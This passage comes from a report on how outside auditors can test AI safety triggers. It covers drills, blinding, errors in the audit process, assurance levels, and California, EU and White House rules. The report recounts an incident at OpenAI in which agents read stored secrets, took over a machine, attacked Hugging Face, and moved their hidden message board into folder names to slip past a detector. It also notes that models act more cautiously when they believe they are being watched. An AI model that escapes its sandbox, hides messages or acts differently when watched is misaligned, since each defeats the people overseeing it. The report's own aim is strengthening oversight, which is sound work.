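| Expiry trigger | An unannounced tool change in a copy of the system | The owner suspends the old approval |
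| Security alert | A harmless script that imitates an agent leaving its sandbox | Staff stop the run within the deadline |
| Incident report | A fictional incident file | Lawyers reach a decision and prepare the form in time |

Before starting, the auditor looks up the required action and deadline in the policy and confirms that the seed meets the trigger's condition. One senior person outside the response team knows about the test and can stop it. The auditor then places the seed where real evidence would enter the process, because a message sent straight to the on-call engineer would skip the detector.

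The clock runs until staff have completed the required action. In an invented series of 20 drills, the results might be:

| Stage reached | Drills | Share of all drills |
|---|---|---|
| Software detects the seed | 19 | 95% |
| On-call engineer opens the alert | 18 | 90% |
| Engineer decides that the run must stop | 12 | 60% |
| Run stops within 30 minutes | 9 | 45% |

A company that tested only its software would report a 95% success rate, but the whole trigger worked in 9 of 20 drills. The 95% interval for its true success rate is about 23% to 68%. Most of the failures occurred when the engineer had to decide, which is also where the process broke down on June 27, and better software would not have prevented those failures.

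The delay between an alert and the response also matters. On July 19, OpenAI's staff began stopping the runs five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 secrets (such as passwords and keys) from a storage service and took full control of one of the underlying machines. The 30-minute rule did not exist then, but a drill could show whether the company can now meet it.

A perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks. If all *n* drills succeed, the lower end of the two-sided 95% interval is

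$$p_L=0.025^{1/n}.$$

| Successes | Lower bound on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 69.2% |
| 20 of 20 | 83.2% |
| 36 of 36 | 90.3% |
| 72 of 72 | 95.0% |

A trigger that passes ten out of ten drills could therefore still fail almost one time in three. The calculation holds only if the drills are independent and resemble the cases the trigger will face. Running one script ten times with the same engineers in one week meets neither condition well.

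### Blinding and unfamiliar cases

Blinding means keeping people from knowing which cases are tests. If engineers know when a drill will take place, the auditor learns only how they behave when they expect one. The person who judges whether they responded correctly should not know which cases were seeds either, because knowing could influence a borderline score. When the seed is a task for a model, the model should not be able to recognise it as a test.

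The auditor should mix in harmless cases that look suspicious. Otherwise a team could pass by stopping everything, and the audit would not measure false alarms. Afterwards, the auditor can check the blinding by asking staff to guess which cases were drills. If half were drills and staff classify 9 of 10 cases correctly, the blinding has probably failed, because random guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time.

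A trigger can pass a blinded test on old cases and still miss new ones that differ from them. On July 6, after OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, the server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. A drill based on the June attack might well have passed that day, but about 35 hours later, agents reached the internet. Their first message board had used text files, and after the rebuild they wrote messages in folder names instead. A detector trained to look for suspicious files could have passed every test built on the May and June evidence and still missed the July board.

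Some of the seeds should therefore come from people who have not seen the detector, and the developer should not learn their contents in advance. The auditor should report results separately for each kind of seed. Suppose a monitor catches 18 of 18 copies of an old attack and 0 of 2 new attacks. Its overall score is 90%, but the two failures are better evidence of how it will handle the next attack than the 18 successes are.

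OpenAI plans to add automatic probes that regularly test whether its controls work. These probes could run many more trials than drills with people can. They will not test whether an engineer who gets a puzzling alert at night stops the run, so the company would still need occasional drills that include people.

### Errors in the audit itself

An audit can produce a convincing number even when its own test is broken. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, demonstrated this with their own work. They were checking five safety benchmarks on two small open models by changing the questions and seeing whether the scores moved only when they should. A new layout, for instance, should not alter a score, while a change that reverses the correct answer usually should. They found five kinds of error in their process, none of which a reader could have detected from the reported results:

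| Failure | What happened in their audit | How it could affect a trigger audit |
|---|---|---|
| The change never reaches the test | The scoring software ignored every change to the answer labels on two benchmarks | A seed goes into a log that the monitor does not read |
| Software misreads the answers | It could read only 44% of one model's answers and marked the other 56% wrong | A search for "paused" misses tickets that say "stopped" |
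| The scoring does not match the purpose | A score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness but meant that the model nearly always preferred the stereotype | The auditor counts a security exploit as a failure in a test of hacking ability |
| The uncertainty calculation separates matched results | An estimate of about 9.5 had an interval 26.4 wide | The auditor compares two versions of a trigger as if they had covered different cases |
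| The result has two opposite meanings | A score did not move at all, which could mean a fair model or a broken benchmark | A silent trigger could mean that there is no danger or that it cannot detect any |

The first error is easy to miss if the auditor checks the wrong part of the software. When the researchers inspected an older part of theirs, only 0.2% and 1.8% of the label changes on the two benchmarks appeared to have no effect. In the part that produced the scores, the figure was 100%. An auditor running a seeded test should therefore confirm that the seed reached the detector, not just that it was sent. Similarly, if the auditor varies an assumption in a risk estimate and the final figure does not change at all, the spreadsheet may not be using the new value.

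Matching results case by case matters most when an auditor compares two versions of a trigger. Suppose the old wording fires on 20 of 40 past cases and the new wording fires on 14 of those 20 and no others. Six cases changed, all from firing to not firing, so the matched difference is 15 percentage points, with an interval from about 4 to 26. If the auditor instead treated the results as two unrelated samples, the interval would run from about −6 to 36, and the auditor might conclude that the amendment changed nothing. *Auditing the Audit* has weaker evidence for this error than for the others, because its wide interval came from an older test of another model and it had no direct comparison with the correct method.

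Repairs can introduce new errors. While fixing the first problem, Li and colleagues changed a scorer so that it looked for two answer words among the 50 words the model considered most likely. Usually neither word was there, so the scorer defaulted to the more common answer, and rewording the questions appeared to have exactly zero effect. They noticed the error only when they inspected the underlying probabilities. After any repair, an auditor should rerun the tests that passed earlier as well as the one that failed.

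The researchers propose six checks before anyone relies on such an audit:

- Fewer than 20% of the changes fail to reach the scorer, and software that extracts answers can read at least 95% of them.
- The original score beats simple guessing by at least two standard errors.
- Changes that should not matter still move the score by at least 0.02, because the method divides by that movement.
- The uncertainty calculation keeps matched results together.
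- The report explains what a good result looks like for each benchmark.
- Each repair comes with a test that would have caught the original fault.

None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six checks, and none could have, because the researchers had not fully implemented the last two. Three combinations were unsuitable for the method, three relied on an unvalidated scorer, two failed a numerical check, and two were exploratory. The study is also a single case, and its cut-offs of 20% and 0.02 would need new justification in a trigger audit. The useful part is its order of work, where the auditor shows that the test could have detected a fault before interpreting the result.

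### Reporting what the audit established

The remaining steps use methods from earlier sections. The auditor recalculates the result with other defensible scoring rules and assumptions, and checks each amendment for signs that it was convenient. The auditor then lists every trigger in the report, including those that could not be tested. Li and colleagues keep their reasons for withholding a verdict separate because each calls for a different remedy. The same applies to triggers, since a missing log calls for access, a vague cut-off for redrafting, and too few drills for more drills.

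Each finding should be narrow enough for somebody to prove it wrong. For the attack on Hugging Face, one might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | OpenAI's security monitoring did not alert staff to the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening |
| Scope | ExploitGym runs from July 8 to 13, 2026 |
| Evidence | OpenAI's published chronology, which contains no alert between July 5 and July 19 |
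| Outside confirmation | For the attack, yes. For the absence of an alert, none |
| Not established | Whether an alert rule covered this activity, or whether staff dismissed an alert that OpenAI did not list |
| What would change the finding | The full alert log for those dates |
| Still valid? | Only for the July system, since OpenAI has replaced much of its monitoring |

The report should also include a history of the audit's own mistakes. Li and colleagues recommend eight entries for each mistake: a label, how and when the auditor found it, which results it affected, what a reader would have believed, whether a repair caused it, how the auditor fixed it, how far the headline figure moved, and whether any of the problem remains. If a seeded test first showed a 95% success rate and a corrected one showed 45%, readers need both figures and the reason for the difference. Publishing only the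 second would hide how easily the auditor could have published the first.

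## Who can do the checking, and with what access

The company that owns a trigger holds much of the evidence needed to audit it, such as alert logs, item-level test results and old policy drafts. An auditor needs enough access to see this evidence, enough skill to interpret it and enough independence to report unwelcome findings. Someone also needs the power to make the company change a bad trigger, and the person who finds the fault rarely has it.

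### Five kinds of checker

| Checker | Independence | Access | Expertise | Power to compel a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | Company employees who report to the board | Potentially everything | Knows the company's systems, may lack audit experience | None, but the board can act |
| Paid outside auditor | Relies on the client for fees and future access | Whatever the contract allows | Often strong in one field, such as biology or deception | None, beyond publishing or withholding approval |
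| Embedded evaluator | Works for an outsider but sits among the staff | Close to that of the company's own risk teams | Similar to an outside auditor's, and grows with time | None, beyond publishing |
| Government institute | No commercial tie, but open to political pressure | Usually voluntary | Varies widely between countries | Only what a law gives it |
| Court or legislature | High | Can order people to produce evidence | Relies on expert witnesses and advisers | Strong but slow |

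An internal audit team checks a company's governance and controls, and reports to the board instead of to the managers it examines. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the work such a team could do at an AI developer into three layers. Model-level audits, which cost the most and go out of date fastest, examine whether tests reflect what a model can do. System-level audits cover monitoring, access controls and incident response. Governance-level audits cover release decisions and who may override them.

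A trigger spans all three layers, so a team that looks only at governance may find that a cut-off was carefully documented and approved, but miss that the test behind it no longer measures anything. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had documented its risks and incident procedures but left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Attackers exploited them in 2017.

Even with better access, internal auditors would also find it hard to tell directors that the board chose too high a level of risk. It is much easier for them to report that a cut-off does not produce the level the board chose.

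A company can staff the audit team with its own employees, hire an outside firm to do all the work, or keep a permanent head of audit who brings in specialists. Gomez and colleagues find the last arrangement the most flexible. It suits trigger audits because the head of audit can obtain sensitive records while a specialist judges whether the testers tried hard enough. Companies usually audit their high-risk areas once a year, which is too slow for a policy that changes several times in a few months. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, so it would fit within a 90-day notice period for weakening a trigger.

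Embedded evaluators work inside a company but for an outside organisation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them in September 2026 as a way to verify that developers were slowing down. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

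Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. This supports embedding evaluators in companies. But Chiodo also expects evaluators who join the staff for drinks on Fridays to find it hard to criticise them, and Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Brundage and colleagues point out that US regulators already use embedded staff to supervise major financial institutions and nuclear plants, so embedding does not necessarily prevent effective oversight. However, those regulators have legal powers, while Anthropic's evaluators could only publish. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, though they would know each company less well.

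Testing from inside a lab can also distort the measurements. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported in August that models tended to give more cautious answers when they believed they were talking to an AI lab's employees. The effects were small on average, but embedded evaluators should still run some tests from accounts that look like those of ordinary customers.

Government institutes do not need a developer's fees. According to Brundage and colleagues' figures from January 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, compared with 21 to 50 staff at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. The US equivalent had much less. An institute may also know classified facts about attackers, which helps it judge whether a weapons threshold is in the right place. But developers mostly take part in outside evaluations voluntarily, so an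 institute that harshly criticised a threshold could lose access to the next model.

Courts and legislatures have the strongest powers and use them late. Under California's SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is relevant to the case but does not decide it. A court would then have good reason to ask what the audit covered, because a developer can obey its own threshold without the threshold being reasonable.

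### What each assurance level lets an auditor conclude

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Standard tests found no sign of a dangerous ability | The ability needs more skilled elicitation, or the company is hiding something |
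| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of test logs, computing and decision records, and staff | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rule | Problems lie outside the sample, or the company has an undisclosed model |
| AAL-3 | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | All models, decisions and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | No hidden training run exceeded an agreed size | Someone has compromised the monitoring or the hardware |
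| AAL-4 | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and surprise inspections | The company kept to its limits even if it was trying to cheat | It used a completely new method of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

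Whoever commissions an audit has to choose its scope as well as its level, because a high level does not guarantee that the audit will examine the triggers themselves. An AAL-4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a company had followed its threshold without revealing that the threshold was worthless.

An auditor with limited access can still show that a trigger failed to fire. Suppose a developer's tests put a model below the cut-off for hacking ability, but an outside auditor with three weeks of ordinary access gets the same model to perform above it. The auditor has shown that the trigger should have fired, and deeper access would add little. But if the auditor can't get the model above the cut-off, that is only weak evidence that the developer was right.

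Other faults take more access to find. Anyone can compare two published versions of a policy, but an auditor needs the internal records available at AAL-2 to discover that a developer ran five tests and reported the most favourable. An auditor might discover a large, secretly trained "teacher" model only at AAL-3, which provides enough access to account for all the developer's computing power.

METR's two studies of Anthropic show how much access can affect an audit's findings. The ten-day test of Claude Opus 5.5 was roughly an AAL-1 exercise and seemed to support Anthropic's view that it had not crossed its threshold for automated research. The November investigation was closer to AAL-2 and put the company near enough to that threshold that people could argue about whether it had crossed it.

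### Which laws and agreements reach the trigger

A scheme reaches the trigger only if a checker can fail a developer for choosing a bad threshold.

| Scheme | Is an outside check compulsory? | What the check covers | Does it reach the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | No | – | No, but it makes some triggers public |
| SB 813 (California) | No | Controls needed to comply with state law | Only if a developer asks the auditor to go further |
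| AB 1405 (California) | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | The same controls, and whether the developer followed its own safety standards | No |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for signatories that can find a qualified evaluator | Models, and the adequacy of risk management | Partly |
| White House accord | Promised, but not enforceable | Whether controls work as intended | No |

SB 1047, the bill that preceded SB 53, would have required annual third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 leaves the audits out. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure instead. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), a large developer's framework must cover the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk, what would trigger an update to the framework, and how much a model has to change before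 it needs a new public report. The developer writes both of these triggers. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the public reports must describe the role of any outside evaluators, but a developer that used none can presumably say so.

Under California's SB 53, a developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, making a materially false statement about compliance or failing to report an incident, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). These violations don't include setting a threshold too high. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that, without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly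 egregious cases.

California can still improve matters somewhat through implementation. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. This choice may matter most for trigger audits, because auditors can't test a threshold that the framework doesn't define.

SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, regulate auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks and identifying metrics for doing so, which is the expertise a trigger audit needs. But the law defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the controls necessary for compliance with state law. An earlier version, described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, also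 included assessments against an "advanced safety standard". Lawmakers dropped that part, which could have let an auditor judge a threshold against something other than the developer's own policy.

AB 1405's independence rules bar auditors from reviewing their own earlier work and from assigning anyone who had material responsibility for the subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. These rules apply only to covered audits. An audit of whether a threshold is low enough probably isn't covered, since state law does not require the threshold to be low enough. If so, an unregistered auditor who had helped write the threshold could legally carry out that audit.

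After the two laws, Newsom issued an executive order on September 18 requesting recommendations by November 16 on embedding evaluators at frontier developers and on independent verification of the developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments. Verification of a framework could include auditing the trigger, if it covers whether the thresholds are sound as well as whether the document is accurate.

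SB 53 has also inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Illinois' SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, so what auditors have to check will matter there first. A developer with a lenient threshold can pass every year unless auditors must also judge whether its framework is adequate. The same issue will arise with any outside check under New York's RAISE Act.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to a trigger audit. It sets some conditions for risk tiers, and Brundage and colleagues add that signatories must undergo independent external evaluation if they can find qualified evaluators. According to Gomez and colleagues, signatories must also make someone responsible for assurance about the adequacy of their risk management. This person could object that a tier is inadequate because it begins well past the point of danger. But the objection goes to the company's own board, and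 the signatory may give the job to an employee. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the code by January 2026.

Under the White House accord of September 29, 2026, companies should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor and a board committee that receives the reports. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord names no auditors, sets no detailed standards for what they must test and carries no penalties. A more basic gap is that auditors assess whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, but the company decides what is intended. If a company sets a limit that comes too late and stops training there, its controls have still worked as intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards,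 and that the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. Either step would be an opportunity to have auditors also assess whether the limits themselves are adequate.

### The condition that brings a company under audit

Every compulsory audit scheme needs a trigger that determines which companies it covers. A mistake in this trigger is unusually serious because if it wrongly excludes a company, no auditor checks any of that company's other triggers.

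In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues examine their own definition, which covers general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. They prefer it to a compute threshold because it looks at what systems can do, but it depends on how fast the field is moving. In an invented example, four companies have models that score 160, 154, 148 and 144 on a general index. A model is in scope if it at least matches the best score of a year ago:

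| Best score a year ago | Recent progress | Models in scope |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | Fast | All four |
| 145 | Moderate | 160, 154 and 148 |
| 158 | Slow | 160 only |

Every row describes the same models. When progress slows, the companies with scores of 154 and 148 escape the audit even though their models are just as dangerous. A fixed cutoff score would avoid this, but it would also subject more and more companies to the audit as ordinary models improved.

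The definition also misses specialised systems. A model trained on biological data could be dangerous in that field and still do badly on general benchmarks. Brundage and colleagues suggest setting several thresholds, some based on general ability and others on specific risks, and covering any system that meets at least one.

SB 53's heavier duties depend on revenue in the previous calendar year as well as on compute. Revenue is a fair measure of whether a company can afford the paperwork, but it measures danger poorly. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence Inc. as a developer that does not prioritize releasing products. A company like that could spend billions of investors' dollars on training and never reach $500 million in revenue, so it would not have to publish a framework for anyone to audit. A fast-growing company whose revenue passes $500 million in March would not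 take on the heavier duties until the following January. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value will depend partly on whether the state keeps updating its definition of "frontier".

A very broad scope can lead auditors to do poor work. Suppose 300 specialists spend half their time on audits, and a proper AAL-2 audit takes five person-years. They have 150 person-years available each year, enough for 30 good audits. If the law covers 60 companies, each audit gets half the work it needs. Regulators could let technically skilled staff quickly exempt harmless companies, though any exemption could be a mistake.

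### Payment and other conflicts of interest

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assemblymember behind AB 1405, has warned that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). SB 813 allows companies to pay evaluators at market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This rules out paying for a favorable result, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

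In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Frontier AI has so few companies that these limits are hard to meet. An auditor whose only clients were the six companies that signed the White House accord would earn 16.7% of its fees from each if they all paid the same. It would need at least seven equal clients to stay under 15%.

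Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator and an industry levy. In an industry with $100 billion in yearly revenue, a levy of 0.05% would raise $50 million, enough for about 50 AAL-2 audits at $1 million each. A levy also separates the fee from the choice of auditor, if the body that collects the money appoints the auditor. There is little evidence yet on how well these arrangements work. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular one, but they would forbid the audited company from paying at AAL-3.

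Even an auditing charity that charges no fees depends on the developer for access to the next model, so a legal right of access would protect it better than a new source of funding.

Some critics worry more about auditors' beliefs than about their income. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump administration officials distrusted evaluators with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has called outside assessments "pseudoscience". The best answer is to publish the method and let an auditor with different views repeat the work. If both find that the same scoring rule reverses the result, their opinions about AI give little reason to doubt the finding.

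### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to limit what auditors see. Leaked model weights would be a disaster for the company and possibly for everyone else. Companies in other industries use "clean rooms" for similar problems, where outsiders examine documents under supervision and take nothing away. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has also tested a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that lets each side of an evaluation keep its material hidden from the other. So far they have tested it only on small models that were not in commercial use.

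Outsiders can also rely on a company's answers, which is cheaper. Gomez and colleagues note that when METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, it worked mainly from responses to a detailed list of assumptions. This method protects secrets well, but its conclusions are only as reliable as the answers.

Secrecy hinders trigger audits less than audits of a whole company, because most parts of a trigger other than the test can safely be public. If a developer still refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. For a trigger audit, this would mean reporting that the developer had not shown that its trigger works.

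Auditors will also have to withhold some of what they find. SB 813 lets its designated organisations redact trade secrets and security information from their annual reports, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. If audits followed the same rule, a regulator could check later whether a redaction had protected a secret or only hidden an embarrassing result.

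### Too few qualified people

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because it cannot audit a role it does not understand. By that standard, very few organisations could audit a leading developer without help.

A lead auditor could hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. A developer's former employees could help with narrow technical questions without leading it. Brundage and colleagues also want to train academics, many of whom already have the technical skills, and to create an accreditation programme with different grades.

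The shortage of experts mostly affects measurement. Many more people know enough law or statistics to check the other parts of a trigger, so regulators could start with those parts and reserve the scarce experts for the tests. The hardest question would remain partly unanswered for a while, but regulators would find the triggers that have no consequence attached or that a manager can change overnight.

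### Who audits the auditors

If a developer's trigger needs an auditor because the developer might be wrong, then the auditor needs checking for the same reason, and so does whoever checks the auditor. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose an independent board modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. The board would set standards for AI auditors, inspect their work and revoke the accreditation of those who failed. A government would give final approval to the standards, but the board would be a non-profit outside government and so could pay enough to hire good staff.

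The best way to inspect an audit is to have someone else repeat it with the same access. Suppose auditors overlook 30 of every 100 faulty triggers. If the board repeats one audit in five and catches 80% of the faulty triggers overlooked in those audits, it finds about 5 of the 30. The direct gain is modest, but the board also learns roughly how often auditors miss a faulty trigger, which nobody currently knows. Auditors who expect a one-in-five chance of inspection are also likely to take more care.

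The second team must not copy the first team's methods. If two teams each miss 30% of faulty triggers and their errors are independent, together they will miss only 9%. If they use the same tests and elicitation methods, they may still miss nearly 30%. The board should therefore let each team choose its own methods, and should record how often the teams disagree.

The regress can stop at some point and still be worthwhile. Each further check costs money and finds fewer errors, so eventually another is not worth adding. The questions also tend to get easier. Finding out whether a model can help build a weapon takes research, but an inspector can often tell from a log whether the auditor's test reached the detector. At the top there has to be a body that answers to the public, such as a legislature, whose members voters can remove without knowing how the test works.

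AI companies or audit firms could capture a board, so Brundage and colleagues propose giving a significant share of its seats to people from outside both industries and letting several governments appoint and remove members. A board could also be too slow, since traditional standards take years to revise and AI changes within months. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose fixing the goals of an audit and leaving the methods flexible.

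California already has part of such a board. Under SB 813, the state agency must develop procedures for suspending auditors over conflicts of interest, false statements or poor records. But the law does not require the agency to repeat any of their audits, and without repeat audits the agency will mostly learn about failures that someone else has noticed.

A board could also close the gap in current schemes by requiring every audit report to state whether the auditor examined the developer's thresholds or took them as given. Readers would then know not to treat a compliance audit as evidence that a threshold is sound. But the board could not make a developer lower a threshold. For that to happen, the auditor's finding has to go to someone with authority over the threshold. In the EU that can be the Commission, while under SB 53 it is usually the developer that wrote the threshold.
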